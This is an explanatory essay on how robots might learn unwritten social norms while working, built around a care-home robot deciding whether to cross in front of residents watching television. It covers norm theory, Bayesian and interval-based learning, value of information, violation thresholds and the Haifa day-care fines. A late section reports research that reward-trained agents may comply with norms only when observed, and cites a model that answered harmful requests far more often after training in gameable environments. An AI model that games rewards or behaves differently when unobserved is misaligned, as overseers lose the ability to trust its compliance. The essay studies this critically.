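# How robots learn social norms while acting, and when they should hold back, watch, ask or try

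## What a social norm is, and what it means to learn one while acting

A social norm is a group's shared standard for which behaviour is required, allowed or forbidden, and people uphold it through their reactions. In many places, the norms include joining the end of a queue and keeping one's voice down in a library. People learn most norms by living among others who follow them and by noticing the looks they get when they break one. A robot that works in a home, a hospital ward or an office has to learn them too. Most norms are unwritten, and the robot has to start work before it has finished learning them.

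A care-home robot might have to bring afternoon snacks to eight residents sitting in a row of armchairs facing a television. The short way from the kitchen to the far chairs runs between the residents and the screen, and the robot does not know whether it may cross there. It can hold back, which means avoiding any action that might break a norm, by taking the long way behind the armchairs or waiting until the programme ends. It can watch what carers and visitors do when they need to get across. It can ask somebody. Or it can try crossing and see how the residents react. Each option has a drawback: holding back lets the tea go cold, watching takes time, questions interrupt people, and crossing may annoy all eight residents. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of norm learning in simulated communities, starts from much the same scene: a new member of staff must work out where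 to walk, when to change the channel and how residents line up for snacks.

Norms can be prohibitions (what people must not do), obligations (what they must do) or permissions (what they may do). The television question is about a prohibition, which is awkward to learn. *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) points out that an obligation tells an agent what to do next, while a prohibition rules out one action and leaves all the others open. People also find prohibitions harder to call to mind. In the paper's study, 80 online participants saw pictures of everyday scenes and had up to a minute to type what one is supposed to do there, or what one is not allowed to do. They produced about 1.5 fewer prohibitions than obligations per scene, and agreed less on the prohibitions. A carer who lists the rules of the common room for the robot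 may well leave out the television, and still object as soon as the robot rolls in front of it.

### What a norm rests on

In *The Grammar of Society*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri explains social norms by two kinds of expectation. An empirical expectation is the belief that enough people in the group behave a certain way in a given type of situation. A normative expectation is the belief that enough people think one ought to behave that way, and may react if one does not. People who follow a social norm prefer to conform provided they hold both beliefs. On this account, a carer walks round behind the armchairs because she thinks that the other carers do so and that the residents expect it of her. If she stopped believing either, she might cut across.

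So a norm does not exist apart from these beliefs. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, imagines the last person alive on earth finding a broken chair. The chair still exists, but norms no longer do, because nobody is left to hold the expectations. The robot therefore cannot see a norm directly, and has to infer the expectations behind the behaviour and reactions it sees.

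The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) also describes a rival theory by Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood, for whom a norm exists when a significant part of a group holds the matching attitudes and a significant part knows that it does. Their definition does not require people to conform. Suppose that everyone in the care home disapproves of crossing in front of the television and everyone knows this, but hurried carers cross all day anyway. Brennan and colleagues would still find a norm there. Bicchieri would doubt it, since nobody expects anybody to comply. Malle and colleagues would agree with her, because their working definition requires that people both demand the behaviour and mostly perform it. The disagreement matters in practice because a robot that copied the carers would offend the residents and break a norm according to Brennan and colleagues, but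 would probably break no norm according to Bicchieri.

Theorists also differ over sanctions, the reactions that mark behaviour as wrong, from a frown to a penalty. Li and colleagues build observable sanctions into their definition of a norm, which suits an experiment because it gives the learner something to see. Bicchieri holds that people might not enforce a social norm at all. The robot might therefore cross, get no reaction and mistakenly conclude that it did nothing wrong. A violation is behaviour that a norm in force forbids, or a failure to do what it requires, whether or not anyone reacts.

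### Norms and what resembles them

A robot is physically able to break a social norm, whereas it cannot pass through a wall. In *NormGym* the simulated newcomer can carry out every forbidden move and is sanctioned only afterwards, so Li and colleagues can test whether a learner separates what is possible from what the community permits. In real rooms, a physical obstacle can also signal a norm. If a footstool stands in the gap in front of the television, a resident may have left it there by accident, or a carer may have put it there to keep people out. The robot could push it aside in either case, but it needs to know whether anyone meant it as a barrier, and it cannot tell that from the footstool's position alone.

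A robot also has to tell norms from preferences. Many people take milk in their coffee, to use the example of Malle and colleagues, but they don't demand that others do the same. They do demand that everyone join the queue at the coffee counter. Suppose one resident scowls whenever anybody walks past the screen. This could be her own dislike or the first visible sign of a shared rule. It is a norm if the others would take her side, and a preference if they would tell her to stop fussing. Her preference may still be worth respecting, but only when she is in the room.

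Mere regularities are the hardest case. Suppose everyone leaves the common room by the left door. The left door may be nearer the lift, the right one may stick, or residents may think it rude to walk out past the dining tables. The footage would look the same in each case. Bicchieri's test is to ask what would change if expectations changed. People brush their teeth in the morning whatever they think others do, so tooth brushing is a collective habit. If residents would use the right door once they learned that nobody minded, then a norm was keeping them to the left. A convention, such as which side of a corridor to walk on, falls between a habit and a norm, because each person gains by doing as the others do and needs no pressure to conform.

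Prohibitions are even harder to learn by watching, because when everyone obeys them there is nothing to see. Bicchieri writes that it is "impossible to determine" from behaviour alone why an action is missing; one has to find out what people believe and expect. She adds that some prohibitions, such as the one against staring at passers-by, can only be learned by trial and error. That may be too strong for a robot that is free to ask, but it explains why a robot can learn so little by watching people who all follow the norm. *NormGym* avoids the problem by making at least one background character break the norm in every learning episode, but a robot in a care home has no guarantee of seeing a violation.

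The state lays down a law, names whom it binds and attaches formal penalties, while a social norm grows out of long interaction and has no identifiable starting date. Laws and norms can conflict, as in Bicchieri's example of a country that outlaws bribery but tolerates it everywhere. Similarly, regulations might require staff to keep a fire door shut, but staff wedge it open every afternoon. A robot that learned only by watching would conclude that the door should be open, so it should take such rules from the written regulations. Moral rules need similar care, because people do not treat them as conditional on what others do. "Nobody else pays" can pass as an excuse for skipping one's dues, as Bicchieri notes, but people do not accept a similar excuse for cruelty.

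### A norm as a function

To reason about norms a machine needs them in a definite form. The simplest comes from Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*. They treat a norm as a function ν (the Greek letter nu) that takes an agent's history of behaviour h, meaning the situations it has been in and what it did in each, and returns one of two values:

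ν(h) = 0 if the history complies with the norm, and ν(h) = 1 if it violates the norm.

Their prohibitions consist of a set of actions and a result that those actions must not bring about. For the snack robot, the action is moving and the result is standing between an occupied armchair and a television that is on. Their obligations consist of a trigger, a goal, and a time within which the agent must reach it. In their simulated orchard, once the river is more than 30% polluted, an agent in the role of cleaner must clean it within 20 steps. Similarly, a care-home robot might have to report to a resident within two minutes of her pressing the call button. The function takes a history because a snapshot of the robot standing still in the kitchen shows neither compliance nor violation unless one knows when the button was pressed. Permissions need no separate function here, since a behaviour is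 permitted when no norm in force returns 1.

This form doesn't record how strongly people feel, so "we'd rather you didn't" and "never do that" both get the value 1. Malle and colleagues add four things: the community, the context (the place, people, roles and time that decide which norms apply), a strength from −1 (the firmest prohibition) through 0 (permission) to +1 (the firmest obligation), and the extent to which people obey. The simpler form lets a robot write down many candidate norms and compare them. For example, "never cross", "never cross while the television is on" and "never cross during the news" are three different functions, but they give the same output on most afternoons.

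### One probability, or an interval

The robot does not know which candidate is in force. One way to express this is to give each candidate a single probability and revise it by Bayes' rule:

P(norm | evidence) = P(evidence | norm) × P(norm) / P(evidence)

P(norm) is the prior, the probability before the evidence, and the left-hand side is the posterior, the probability after it. Suppose the robot's prior for the norm "never cross while the television is on" is 0.5. It then sees a carer go the long way round, although the short way would have saved her time. If 90% of carers would do this with the norm in force and 30% without it, the posterior is 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.75. Next, another carer walks straight across. The chance of that is 10% with the norm and 70% without it, so the probability drops to 0.1 × 0.75 / (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.25) = 0.3. These figures are invented,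 but Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents reason in this way. The agents assume that others pursue their own interests while complying with shared norms, so a detour that takes extra time is evidence of a norm. They also assume that everybody else already knows the norms for certain, a simplification that Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan concede may be inaccurate.

A single probability can conceal something the robot needs. A value of 0.5 may mean that it has seen nothing, or that it has heard from a hundred people who split down the middle. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, use two numbers in place of one. They draw on Dempster–Shafer theory, a method for combining uncertain evidence. The lower number measures the support for the norm, and the upper number is 1 minus the support for its opposite. The centre of the interval gives the estimated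 endorsement, and the width shows how little evidence there is. Their example is a library:

| Norm in the library | Interval | Centre | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation to be quiet | 0.9 to 1 | 0.95 | 0.1 |
| Permission to read | 0.8 to 0.95 | 0.875 | 0.15 |
| Prohibition on yelling | 0.9 to 1 | 0.95 | 0.1 |
| Obligation to talk | 0 to 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Prohibition on talking | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.3 |

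The first three intervals are narrow and high, so the agent has good evidence that these norms hold. The fourth is near zero, so almost certainly nobody has a duty to talk. Sarathy and colleagues describe the fifth as wider than the fourth and as a sign of little evidence, but both are 0.3 wide. They differ only in their centres, and an interval can be centred near the middle because people disagree.

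In the simplest case of Sarathy and colleagues' learning rule, each source answers yes (1) or no (0), and the agent replaces each end of the interval with a weighted average of its old value and the new answer. Suppose the old value has a weight of 0.9 and the new answer 0.1. An agent that knows nothing starts at 0 to 1. A "yes" moves the interval to 0.1 to 1, and a "no" after that moves it to 0.09 to 0.9. Either answer shrinks the width by a tenth, so the width depends on the number of answers, while the centre follows the balance between yes and no. Sarathy and colleagues ran their algorithm on judgements from people who had looked at pictures of a library and said which actions one may perform there. Everyone permitted reading, and its interval was 0.63 to 1. Only 42% permitted talking, and its interval was 0.27 to 0.64, which is also 0.37 wide. There were no data for drinking, so its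 interval stayed at 0 to 1.

The robot's intervals for talking and drinking have almost the same midpoint, but they call for different responses. The robot knows little about whether drinking is acceptable, so nearly any evidence will help, and it should watch or ask. It already has evidence about talking, and that evidence shows that people disagree. More answers like these would narrow the interval around the same middling value. The robot should instead look for what explains the disagreement (perhaps talking is fine at the checkout desk and unwelcome among the shelves), or go by the people present and hold back if they might mind. In the common room, asking one resident may be enough if the robot simply doesn't know the norm, but if the residents are split, it will hear only one side's answer.

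The interval can also mislead. Sarathy and colleagues gave a second simulated agent an unreliable sense of its location as it walked from the library to a boardroom, where everyone permits talking. The agent counted some boardroom evidence towards the library and ended with an interval of 0.57 to 0.78 for talking in the library, which is narrower than the first agent's and misses the true 42%. A narrow interval reflects a lot of evidence, but some of that evidence may come from another room. A Bayesian robot can also distinguish ignorance from disagreement by keeping a whole distribution over the share of residents who object. The distribution is flat when the robot is ignorant and peaked near one half when it has found the residents divided. The robot loses this distinction if it reduces the distribution to one number.

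### Learning before the job and learning on it

Designers can train a robot beforehand, on recorded data or in simulation, where its mistakes don't affect the residents. In online learning, the robot learns while acting, so its mistakes have real effects. Malle and colleagues propose training the system beforehand and then continuing with online learning. Researchers first survey a community for its norms. The system then plays a game in which it proposes actions and people correct it, and after that it practises in virtual reality. It starts work only after these stages, and it keeps updating as it works.

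The early stages help, but they leave much to learn. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested three large AI models, trained on text and images, on 550 simulated everyday tasks that could be completed politely or rudely, such as reaching a destination by the crosswalk or straight across the road. When norms were not mentioned, the models reached the goal 67.4% of the time and followed the norm 24.7% of the time. Reminding them of the general category of norm helped, and stating the rule helped more. So the models could often comply once prompted, but they tended not to notice on their own that a norm applied. These were also familiar norms that appear often in training data, whereas no data set contains what eight particular residents think about their television.

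Li and colleagues isolate that second gap by making their 50 norms arbitrary, so they can't have appeared in any model's training data. The newcomer spends 200 steps in a community with a hidden norm and is then tested on new tasks. The best language model finished its task without a violation in 55.3% of test episodes. In their formal set-up, the newcomer's reward at each step of the learning phase is its task reward, minus a fixed penalty if it was sanctioned. But the headline score covers only the episodes after learning has ended.

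That omission matters in a care home. Suppose two robots have both learned by evening that the residents want a clear view, one by watching for an hour and the other by crossing in front of them ten times. A test that evening would rate the robots equal, although the second has spoilt an afternoon's viewing and the residents may already want it gone. Designers can reset a simulation and run the day again, but an evaluation of a robot that learns online should count every violation from the first delivery onwards, as well as the snacks that arrived late because the robot was being careful.

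## Weighing what an action teaches against the norm it may break

Every way of learning about the television has a downside for someone, so the robot has to judge whether a lesson justifies it. It can measure a lesson in two ways. Information gain is the expected fall in the robot's uncertainty about the norms, measured in bits. Value of information is the expected improvement in its later choices. The two often rise together, but a robot that treats them as the same will go to great trouble to learn things it has no use for.

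### Information gain and value of information

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. If the robot gives a norm the probability p, the entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and the robot has no idea either way, and 0 when the robot is certain. The information gain of an observation is the entropy before it minus the average entropy after it, with each possible observation weighted by its probability.

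In an invented example, the robot assigns a probability of 0.3 to a norm against crossing in front of the television, so the entropy is 0.88 bits. It watches one visitor who needs to reach the far side of the room. People cross in front of the television with probability 0.1 if the norm holds and 0.6 if it does not, so the chance that she will cross is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.45. If she crosses, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of the norm to 0.03 / 0.45, or about 0.07, and the entropy drops to 0.35 bits. If she goes round, the probability rises to 0.27 / 0.55, or about 0.49, and the entropy rises to almost 1 bit. The average entropy after watching her is 0.45 × 0.35 + 0.55 × 1.00 = 0.71 bits, so the expected information gain is 0.17 bits. However, there is a 0.55 chance that she will go round and leave the robot less certain than before.

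Suppose the home has a chapel on a floor the robot cannot reach, and the robot thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the chapel has a rule of silence. Asking a carer would settle this and give the robot one bit of information, about six times as much as watching the visitor. But the answer has zero value, because the robot will make the same deliveries by the same routes whatever the carer says.

### Twenty deliveries past the television

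Putting a value on learning about the television requires some stakes, which are also invented. The robot has 20 deliveries ahead of it. Crossing saves time worth 1 point compared with going round. The robot loses 10 points for each violation and 0.5 points for each question, because asking interrupts someone. The answer is always right. If the robot crosses, it learns for certain from the residents' reaction whether the norm holds.

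| Plan | Total if there is no norm (probability 0.7) | Total if there is a norm (probability 0.3) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go round | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always cross | 20 | −180 | −40 |
| Ask, then follow the answer | 19.5 | −0.5 | 13.5 |
| Cross once, then follow the reaction | 20 | −9 | 11.3 |

If the robot has no way to learn, its best plan is to go round every time, which earns 0 points. With a reliable answer and no penalty for asking, it could expect 0.7 × 20 = 14 points, so the value of the answer is 14 points. Deducting the 0.5-point penalty for asking leaves 13.5.

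Asking and trying both gain the full 0.88 bits and lead to the same behaviour afterwards, so they differ only in their penalties. Asking has a certain penalty of 0.5, while a trial crossing has a penalty of 9 with probability 0.3, or 2.7 on average. Asking is therefore better than trying as long as its penalty is below 2.7, however many deliveries remain. Whether trying is better than going round does depend on the number of deliveries. Crossing once has an expected total of −0.6 with three left and 0.1 with four.

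Whether the robot should try also depends heavily on how bad a violation is. If the penalty is 1,000 points, crossing once has an expected total of −285.7, which is far worse than going round. The break-even penalty is about 48 points. Asking still yields 13.5, provided the question itself breaks no norm. The robot will rarely know how much the residents would mind a violation. If it cannot tell whether the penalty is nearer 10 or 1,000 points, it does not know whether to try and should ask instead.

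What, then, is it worth to watch the visitor first? The observation gains 0.17 bits in every case, but its value depends on what else the robot can do:

- A robot that can neither ask nor read reactions would otherwise go round every time. If it sees the visitor cross, it can expect a third of a point from each crossing of its own, or 6.7 points over 20 deliveries. It has a 45% chance of seeing this, so the observation is worth 3 points.
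- A robot that can ask for 0.5 points should ask whatever the visitor does. The observation changes nothing and is worth 0.
- If a question costs 1 point, the robot should ask after a detour but simply try after seeing a crossing. The observation is worth 0.18 points.

These figures overstate the value of trying and asking, because real carers sometimes give wrong answers and residents may be too polite to react to a violation. They are also based on the assumption that everyone in the room shares one norm. With a less reliable source, the robot would still have some uncertainty after the lesson, and watching the visitor as well could again be somewhat useful.

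### A weighted sum or a limit

A designer can build the trade-off into the robot as a single score for each action:

score = expected reward + β × information gain − expected cost of violations

For each candidate norm that the action would break, the robot multiplies the cost of breaking it by the probability that the norm holds. The expected cost of violations is the sum of these products. The weight β (beta) is the number of points the robot would give up for one bit of information. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan use this score without the middle term, so their agents subtract the expected cost of violations from their reward but get no points for learning anything.

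*Normative active inference* (Constant, Albarracin and Friston, 2025) does include a term of this kind. In its simulation, a self-driving car must decide whether to cross a solid line to let an emergency vehicle pass. The car favours the course of action with the lowest expected free energy, which is the sum of risk and ambiguity. Risk is the gap between the outcomes the car predicts and the outcomes it prefers. Ambiguity is how unpredictable its observations would be even if it knew the true state of the world. When ambiguity is low, its observations are a better guide to that state. The car's preferences depend on context, so staying in lane can rank first on an ordinary road and lower when an ambulance is behind.

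The weight β in a weighted sum is hard to choose because the value of a bit changes through the afternoon. In the care home, a robot that looks only one delivery ahead gives crossing a score of 1 + 0.88β − 3, so it will cross if β is above about 2.3. At the first delivery, knowing the norm adds an expected 0.7 × 19 = 13.3 points to the remaining deliveries, or about 15 points per bit. At the last delivery before the robot leaves the home for good, knowing the norm adds nothing. With β fixed at 3, the robot would be too timid at the start if the penalty for a violation were much more than 10, but it would still make a trial crossing on the last delivery. It would also give up as many as 3 points to learn about the chapel. A robot that plans over all 20 deliveries needs no bonus, because its later rewards already include the benefit of learning, and a bonus would count that benefit twice. However,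 planning that far ahead over many possible norms takes a great deal of computation.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan avoid some of that computation with two shortcuts. Under sampling, an agent draws a set of norms at random according to its beliefs, obeys that set for a while and then draws again. The snack robot would leave out the television norm in 70% of draws, and would then cross. It therefore explores without calculating what exploring is worth. Under thresholding, an agent obeys every norm whose probability is above a set level. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that thresholding may suit cases where violations have serious consequences, but this holds only if the threshold is low. With a threshold of 0.95, the level at which they count a norm as learned, a robot would be free to break a norm it considered 90% likely.

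The alternative to a weighted sum is a limit. The robot seeks as much information as it can, but only through actions whose chance of breaking a norm stays below a fixed level:

maximise information gain, subject to P(violation) ≤ δ

If δ (delta) is 0.05, the robot may not cross while the norm has a probability of 0.3, but it may watch and ask. Seeing one visitor cross lowers the probability to 0.07, which is still too high. Seeing a second lowers it to about 0.01, and the robot may then cross. The size of the gain doesn't affect this, so the robot stays behind the armchairs until the evidence changes, whether the gain is twenty deliveries or two thousand.

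A limit also has weaknesses. It treats a 10-point violation and a 1,000-point violation alike, unless the designer sets a stricter limit for more serious norms. Small risks add up too. If the robot takes 20 independent actions, each with a 5% chance of breaking some norm, it has a 64% chance of breaking at least one, so the designer may want a limit for the whole afternoon as well as for each action. And if the robot never gets any evidence, it will always go round. Methods for safe exploration try to solve this problem.

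Li and colleagues use both forms in *NormGym*. During learning, a large enough task reward could outweigh the penalty for being sanctioned, but the test afterwards allows no violations. A newcomer that learned to accept an occasional penalty for a quicker route could therefore score well during learning and still fail the test.

### Breaking a norm once in order to keep it

A defender of the trial crossing might say that it prevents worse. The argument has five premises:

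1. The robot does not know whether the norm holds, and it will face the same choice many times.
2. If it stays ignorant, it will break the norm on some of those occasions.
3. One crossing now would reveal the norm, and the robot would then comply.
4. A violation is equally bad whenever it happens, so one now is better than several later.
5. The robot cannot find out in any less harmful way.

If all five are true, the robot should cross now, even though it may be breaking a norm.

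Premise 2 is false for the snack robot, because it can go round every time and break no norm. If it crosses once and heeds the reaction, the expected number of violations is 0.3, compared with 6 if it always crosses and 0 if it always goes round. The reason to try crossing is therefore to deliver faster, and the residents may not think that justifies the added risk of a violation.

Premise 2 becomes plausible when every action might break a norm. Suppose that rolling behind the armchairs might startle people, and the robot knows only that the residents object to one of the two routes, with even odds. If it never learns which, it will commit an average of 10 violations in 20 deliveries. If it picks a route and switches if the residents object, the average falls to half a violation. The argument works here if premise 5 is also true. But premise 5 is false when a carer is in earshot, because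 the robot could ask and expect to commit no violations. The argument is therefore strongest when the robot has no safe option, has nobody to ask and cannot put off the delivery, which should be rare in a staffed care home. Even then, it assumes that adding up violations is fair.

### Who pays for the lesson

A total score doesn't show who gains and who loses. When the robot crosses, the people in the far chairs get their tea sooner and the home saves some of the robot's time, but everyone in the row loses their view. The designer can include the residents' annoyance in the penalty for a violation, but that doesn't mean the residents agreed to the crossing.

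The problem gets worse when the lesson benefits people elsewhere. Suppose the manufacturer copies what this robot learns to 99 other homes with the same norm. One trial now serves 2,000 deliveries instead of 20, and trying stays better than going round until the penalty assigned to the violation reaches about 4,670, up from about 48. The calculation would then allow a far worse offence against eight residents for the convenience of strangers. If the later benefits go to the same eight people, the objection is weaker, but it remains, because the resident who most minds the crossing may be the one who cares least about getting tea promptly.

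Getting the residents' consent helps more than calculating whether what the robot would learn outweighs the norm it might break. If they agree to let the robot try both routes on Tuesday afternoon, its crossing probably breaks no norm. But the robot, or somebody on its behalf, has to ask them first.

### Norms that leave no room for weighing

A deeper objection is that some norms require people not to do this weighing at all. As Heuer (2023) explains in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that some obligations are protected reasons. A protected reason combines an ordinary reason to do something with an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act for certain kinds of reasons. Such an obligation need not be especially strong. Heuer's example is a promise to meet a friend for lunch, which gives way if an elderly relative urgently needs help. On Raz's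 view, the promise still differs from an ordinary reason because it excludes some considerations regardless of their weight.

Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to AI agents in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*. They imagine an agent that negotiates a deal by email and must not disclose the private messages it handles. Saving the deal is no reason to disclose them. But if a message reveals a threat to someone's safety, forwarding it may be right, because another norm, rather than the agent's task, justifies the exception.

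A robot in a care home could learn a good deal about a resident's sense of privacy by opening one of her letters and watching her face. Most people would say that the value of this lesson should not count at all, even if the robot had 2,000 letters to deliver, though a medical emergency might still justify opening one. Crossing in front of the television seems different, since a carer in a hurry can apologise and nobody thinks she has wronged them. Baum and colleagues draw a similar line between speed limits, which they think people are meant to weigh against the time saved, and norms against fraud or breaches of confidence. They suggest that norms like those against fraud typically protect particular people from being used for someone else's ends. A robot that broke such a norm in order to learn about it would clearly be using someone in this way.

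Philosophers disagree about whether exclusionary reasons exist and how they work. Adams defends them but rejects Raz's account, which is based on what motivates a person, in favor of one based on what can justify a choice. Adams argues that we often want a choice to have a certain character, which it can have only if it rests on a restricted set of reasons. Adams's account suits a robot better because a designer only has to decide which considerations the robot's planner may count, not whether the robot has motives.

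The theory is less helpful when the robot doesn't know whether the norm exists. If the norm is real, the robot must ignore what it would gain by crossing, but if there is no norm, holding back wastes people's time. Multiplying the exclusion by the probability that the norm exists, say 0.3, would bring back the weighing that the exclusion was meant to rule out. But treating every conceivable norm as binding would leave the robot unable to move. A reasonable compromise is to limit the chance of violation, which lets the robot weigh the evidence that a norm exists but not the benefit of breaking it.

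### The day-care fines

In the worked example, the penalty for a violation is a fixed number. But charging people for breaking a norm may change how they treat it. The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine is a Price*, in which Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind whenever parents collected their children late. For four weeks they only counted the late arrivals. They then introduced a fine at six centres chosen at random, of 10 shekels per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. After twelve weeks they removed it without explanation. The fine was small but not trivial, since a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour.

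The averages below, in late arrivals per centre per week, come from their figures for each centre:

| Centres | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four without | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled at the centres that introduced a fine, and it stayed high after the fine was removed. One of Gneezy and Rustichini's explanations is that the fine taught parents what to expect if they were late. The contract did not mention latecomers, so parents may have feared that coming late too often would lead to something drastic, such as the centre excluding their child. The fine suggested that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen. Lateness climbed over three to four weeks, which fits the idea that parents were testing how far they could go. When the fine ended, they still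 knew what they had learned. Another common explanation is that the fine turned the teacher's extra time into something parents could buy, so they no longer felt guilty about taking it.

The field study shows that a penalty can backfire, but it doesn't show that penalties usually do. It covered six fined centres in one city, and Gneezy and Rustichini expect that a very large fine would have stopped the lateness. Their preliminary draft of *A Fine is a Price* (1998) listed a seventh fined centre, where lateness hardly changed. They left it out of the published article, explaining that the records of two of the original twelve centres were incomplete. Lateness would still have almost doubled on average with that centre included. *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, an attempt by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues to reproduce the result, raises more doubt. They described the situation to people in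 online surveys and asked how late they expected to be. Fines reduced the expected lateness, and people's concern about how others would judge them did not shift as the original explanation would suggest. However, these participants were only imagining the situation, while the Haifa parents discovered over several weeks what they could get away with.

The study suggests that the robot's penalty for a violation may not stay at 10. If the robot apologises and crosses whenever its sum is positive, carers and visitors may conclude that an apology makes crossing acceptable. On Bicchieri's account, a norm rests on what people expect of one another, so enough crossings could erode it. A similar process may have occurred in one of Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's simulations, where agents resampled the norms they would obey every ten steps and newcomers learned from their elders. Over three generations,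 the community forgot all its original obligations. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suspect that agents abandoned obligations halfway through fulfilling them, which gave others less to learn from, though obligations were also harder to observe. In Haifa, punctuality did not recover within four weeks of the fine's removal. A robot that weakens a norm by testing it may also be unable to restore it by stopping.

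The study also shows that a fine for breaking a norm may not compensate the people who bear the burden. The fines went to the owner of the centre, while the teachers who stayed late got nothing extra.

### Whether reward can convey more than a price

Engineers often teach a machine norms by subtracting penalties from its reward. Baum and colleagues argue that this kind of training can convey a norm only as a price. They have in mind AI agents that companies train by rewarding and penalising behaviour, but the steps carry over to a snack robot trained in the same way:

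1. Training affects the robot's behaviour only through the reward it gives to behaviour that somebody scores.
2. A reward can represent a norm only as a cost. It cannot take an action off the list of options that the robot weighs.
3. So the robot will break the norm whenever it gains more than the cost, even if it is certain to be caught.
4. Training charges the cost only when somebody notices the violation.
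5. So training does not penalise a robot that complies only when it would be caught, any more than one that always complies. If the task sometimes requires an unnoticed violation, the first robot even earns more.

If the penalty comes from residents' complaints, for example, the robot loses nothing by crossing in front of residents who are too frail to complain. *Norms at a Price* (Baum, Binkytė and Jahn, 2026) had made a narrower argument, which concerned only whether anyone notices the violation. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* adds that a large enough gain can outweigh a penalty even when every violation is detected. This also applies to *NormGym*, where a sanction follows every violation.

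Baum and colleagues also cite some evidence that rewards can override trained norms, such as refusing harmful requests. When a visible grader rewarded a language model for answering such requests, the model did so in 29% of cases after further training in environments that could be gamed, up from 0.7% before that training. However, the extra training had encouraged the model to chase rewards.

They consider several replies, including ranking the objectives so that complying with the norm always comes before finishing the task. They accept that a strict ranking would stop the task from outweighing the norm, but object that it fixes the same priorities in every context, that practical methods enforce it only within a tolerance, and that it still counts only the violations somebody noticed. The first problem looks manageable for a robot with few norms, especially if its designers let the ranking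 vary with context, as Constant and colleagues do with preferences, but the last problem remains.

Another reply is to train with an explicit constraint. Safe RLHF, a method for training language models, treats harmlessness as a constraint and enforces it by adjusting a multiplier until the model satisfies the constraint on average. Baum and colleagues call the multiplier a "shadow price", and they are right that it works like one during training, since a large enough gain in one case can still outweigh a violation in that case. A limit that the robot checks before each action is different because it applies however large the gain.

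One could also give the robot written rules. Baum and colleagues agree that changing the text changes what an agent does, but point out that past rewards have shaped how the agent responds to text. Whenever somebody is checking, an agent that follows the rules because they are rules will look the same as one that follows them only when doing so brings a reward.

Their argument fits learning from demonstrations least well. They concede that such training does not penalize violations, so their point about penalties does not apply, although demonstrations reveal just as little about what the robot will do unobserved. They also allow that a trained network might develop something like a real limit, but they claim that reward does not select for one and that no behavioural test can show it is there.

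Baum and colleagues want designers to make it impossible for a robot to violate norms that no gain should outweigh, instead of penalizing the violation. A robot without a gripper that can open envelopes will not read the post, and a fixed layer of software could keep it out of bathrooms whatever action its planner ranks highest. This works only for violations that somebody can specify in advance. Baum and colleagues expect vaguer norms, such as those against misleading people, to keep depending on training and oversight.

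A norm the robot has yet to learn is hard to specify in advance. *Norms at a Price* proposes that one system learn the norms from people's corrections and keep them in a form people can inspect, while a separate layer enforces them. The robot could still be wrong about the television, but it could not decide to break a norm it had learned to bring the tea promptly. Until people make the first corrections, the separate layer has nothing to enforce, and the designers still have to decide whether actions that might break an unknown norm are initially allowed or forbidden.

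## Holding back when the norm is uncertain

A conservative robot complies with every norm whose probability is above a threshold θ (theta) and ignores the rest, because it would never move if it obeyed every possible norm.

### Where to set the threshold

In the television example, crossing saves 1 point and a violation costs 10. If the norm has probability p, one crossing has an expected score of 1 − 10p, while going round scores 0. Crossing is therefore better only if p is below 0.1. In general,

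θ = benefit of the action / cost of violating the norm

Comparing the two possible mistakes gives the same answer. Going round when there is no norm wastes 1 point, and crossing when there is one loses 9 points overall. If p is the probability that the norm exists, the expected loss is 1 − p for going round and 9p for crossing. These are equal when p is 0.1. The robot starts with p at 0.3, so it goes round. If it then sees one visitor cross, p drops to 0.07 and the robot may cross too.

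If the penalty for a violation is 1,000 points, the threshold falls to 0.001. But if a diabetic resident in a far chair urgently needs juice, getting it to her sooner might be worth 50 points. That exceeds the 10-point penalty for a violation, so the robot should cross even if it is sure of the norm. The formula does not suit norms that people should not weigh against benefits at all, such as the one against opening a resident's letters. Designers would have to set a very low threshold for those themselves.

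The formula is conservative because it leaves out the value of what the robot would learn by crossing. If a robot has 20 deliveries ahead and could learn the norm from a single reaction, a trial crossing would do better on average than always going round, as long as the probability that the norm forbids crossing is no higher than 0.69.

The formula also treats one norm at a time. Crossing might block the view, startle the resident at the end of the row, or intrude on a space that residents keep clear for a wheelchair. If the robot gives each of these norms a probability of 0.06, each falls below the threshold. But if each violation loses 10 points, the total expected loss is 1.8 points, and the benefit of crossing is only 1 point. The robot should add up the expected losses before comparing them with the benefit.

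Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan count a norm as acquired when the learner's probability for it reaches 0.95. That threshold is reasonable for grading a learner but poor for deciding when to start complying. A robot that used it would still cross at 0.94, with an expected loss of 8.4 points each time. The threshold would suit a violation that lost the robot about 1.05 points, hardly more than it loses by walking round the armchairs. In their simulated orchard, where the experienced agents practised five norms, the learner had acquired on average 25% of them after 75 steps, 57% after 150 and 83% after 300. An agent that complied only with acquired norms would have been free to break three quarters of them after 75 steps and about one in six after 300. The learner gave one real norm, a farmer's duty to pay the cleaner, an average probability of only 0.4 after 300 steps. Farmers had to run after the cleaner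 to pay, and the learner often took their failures as a sign that there was no such duty.

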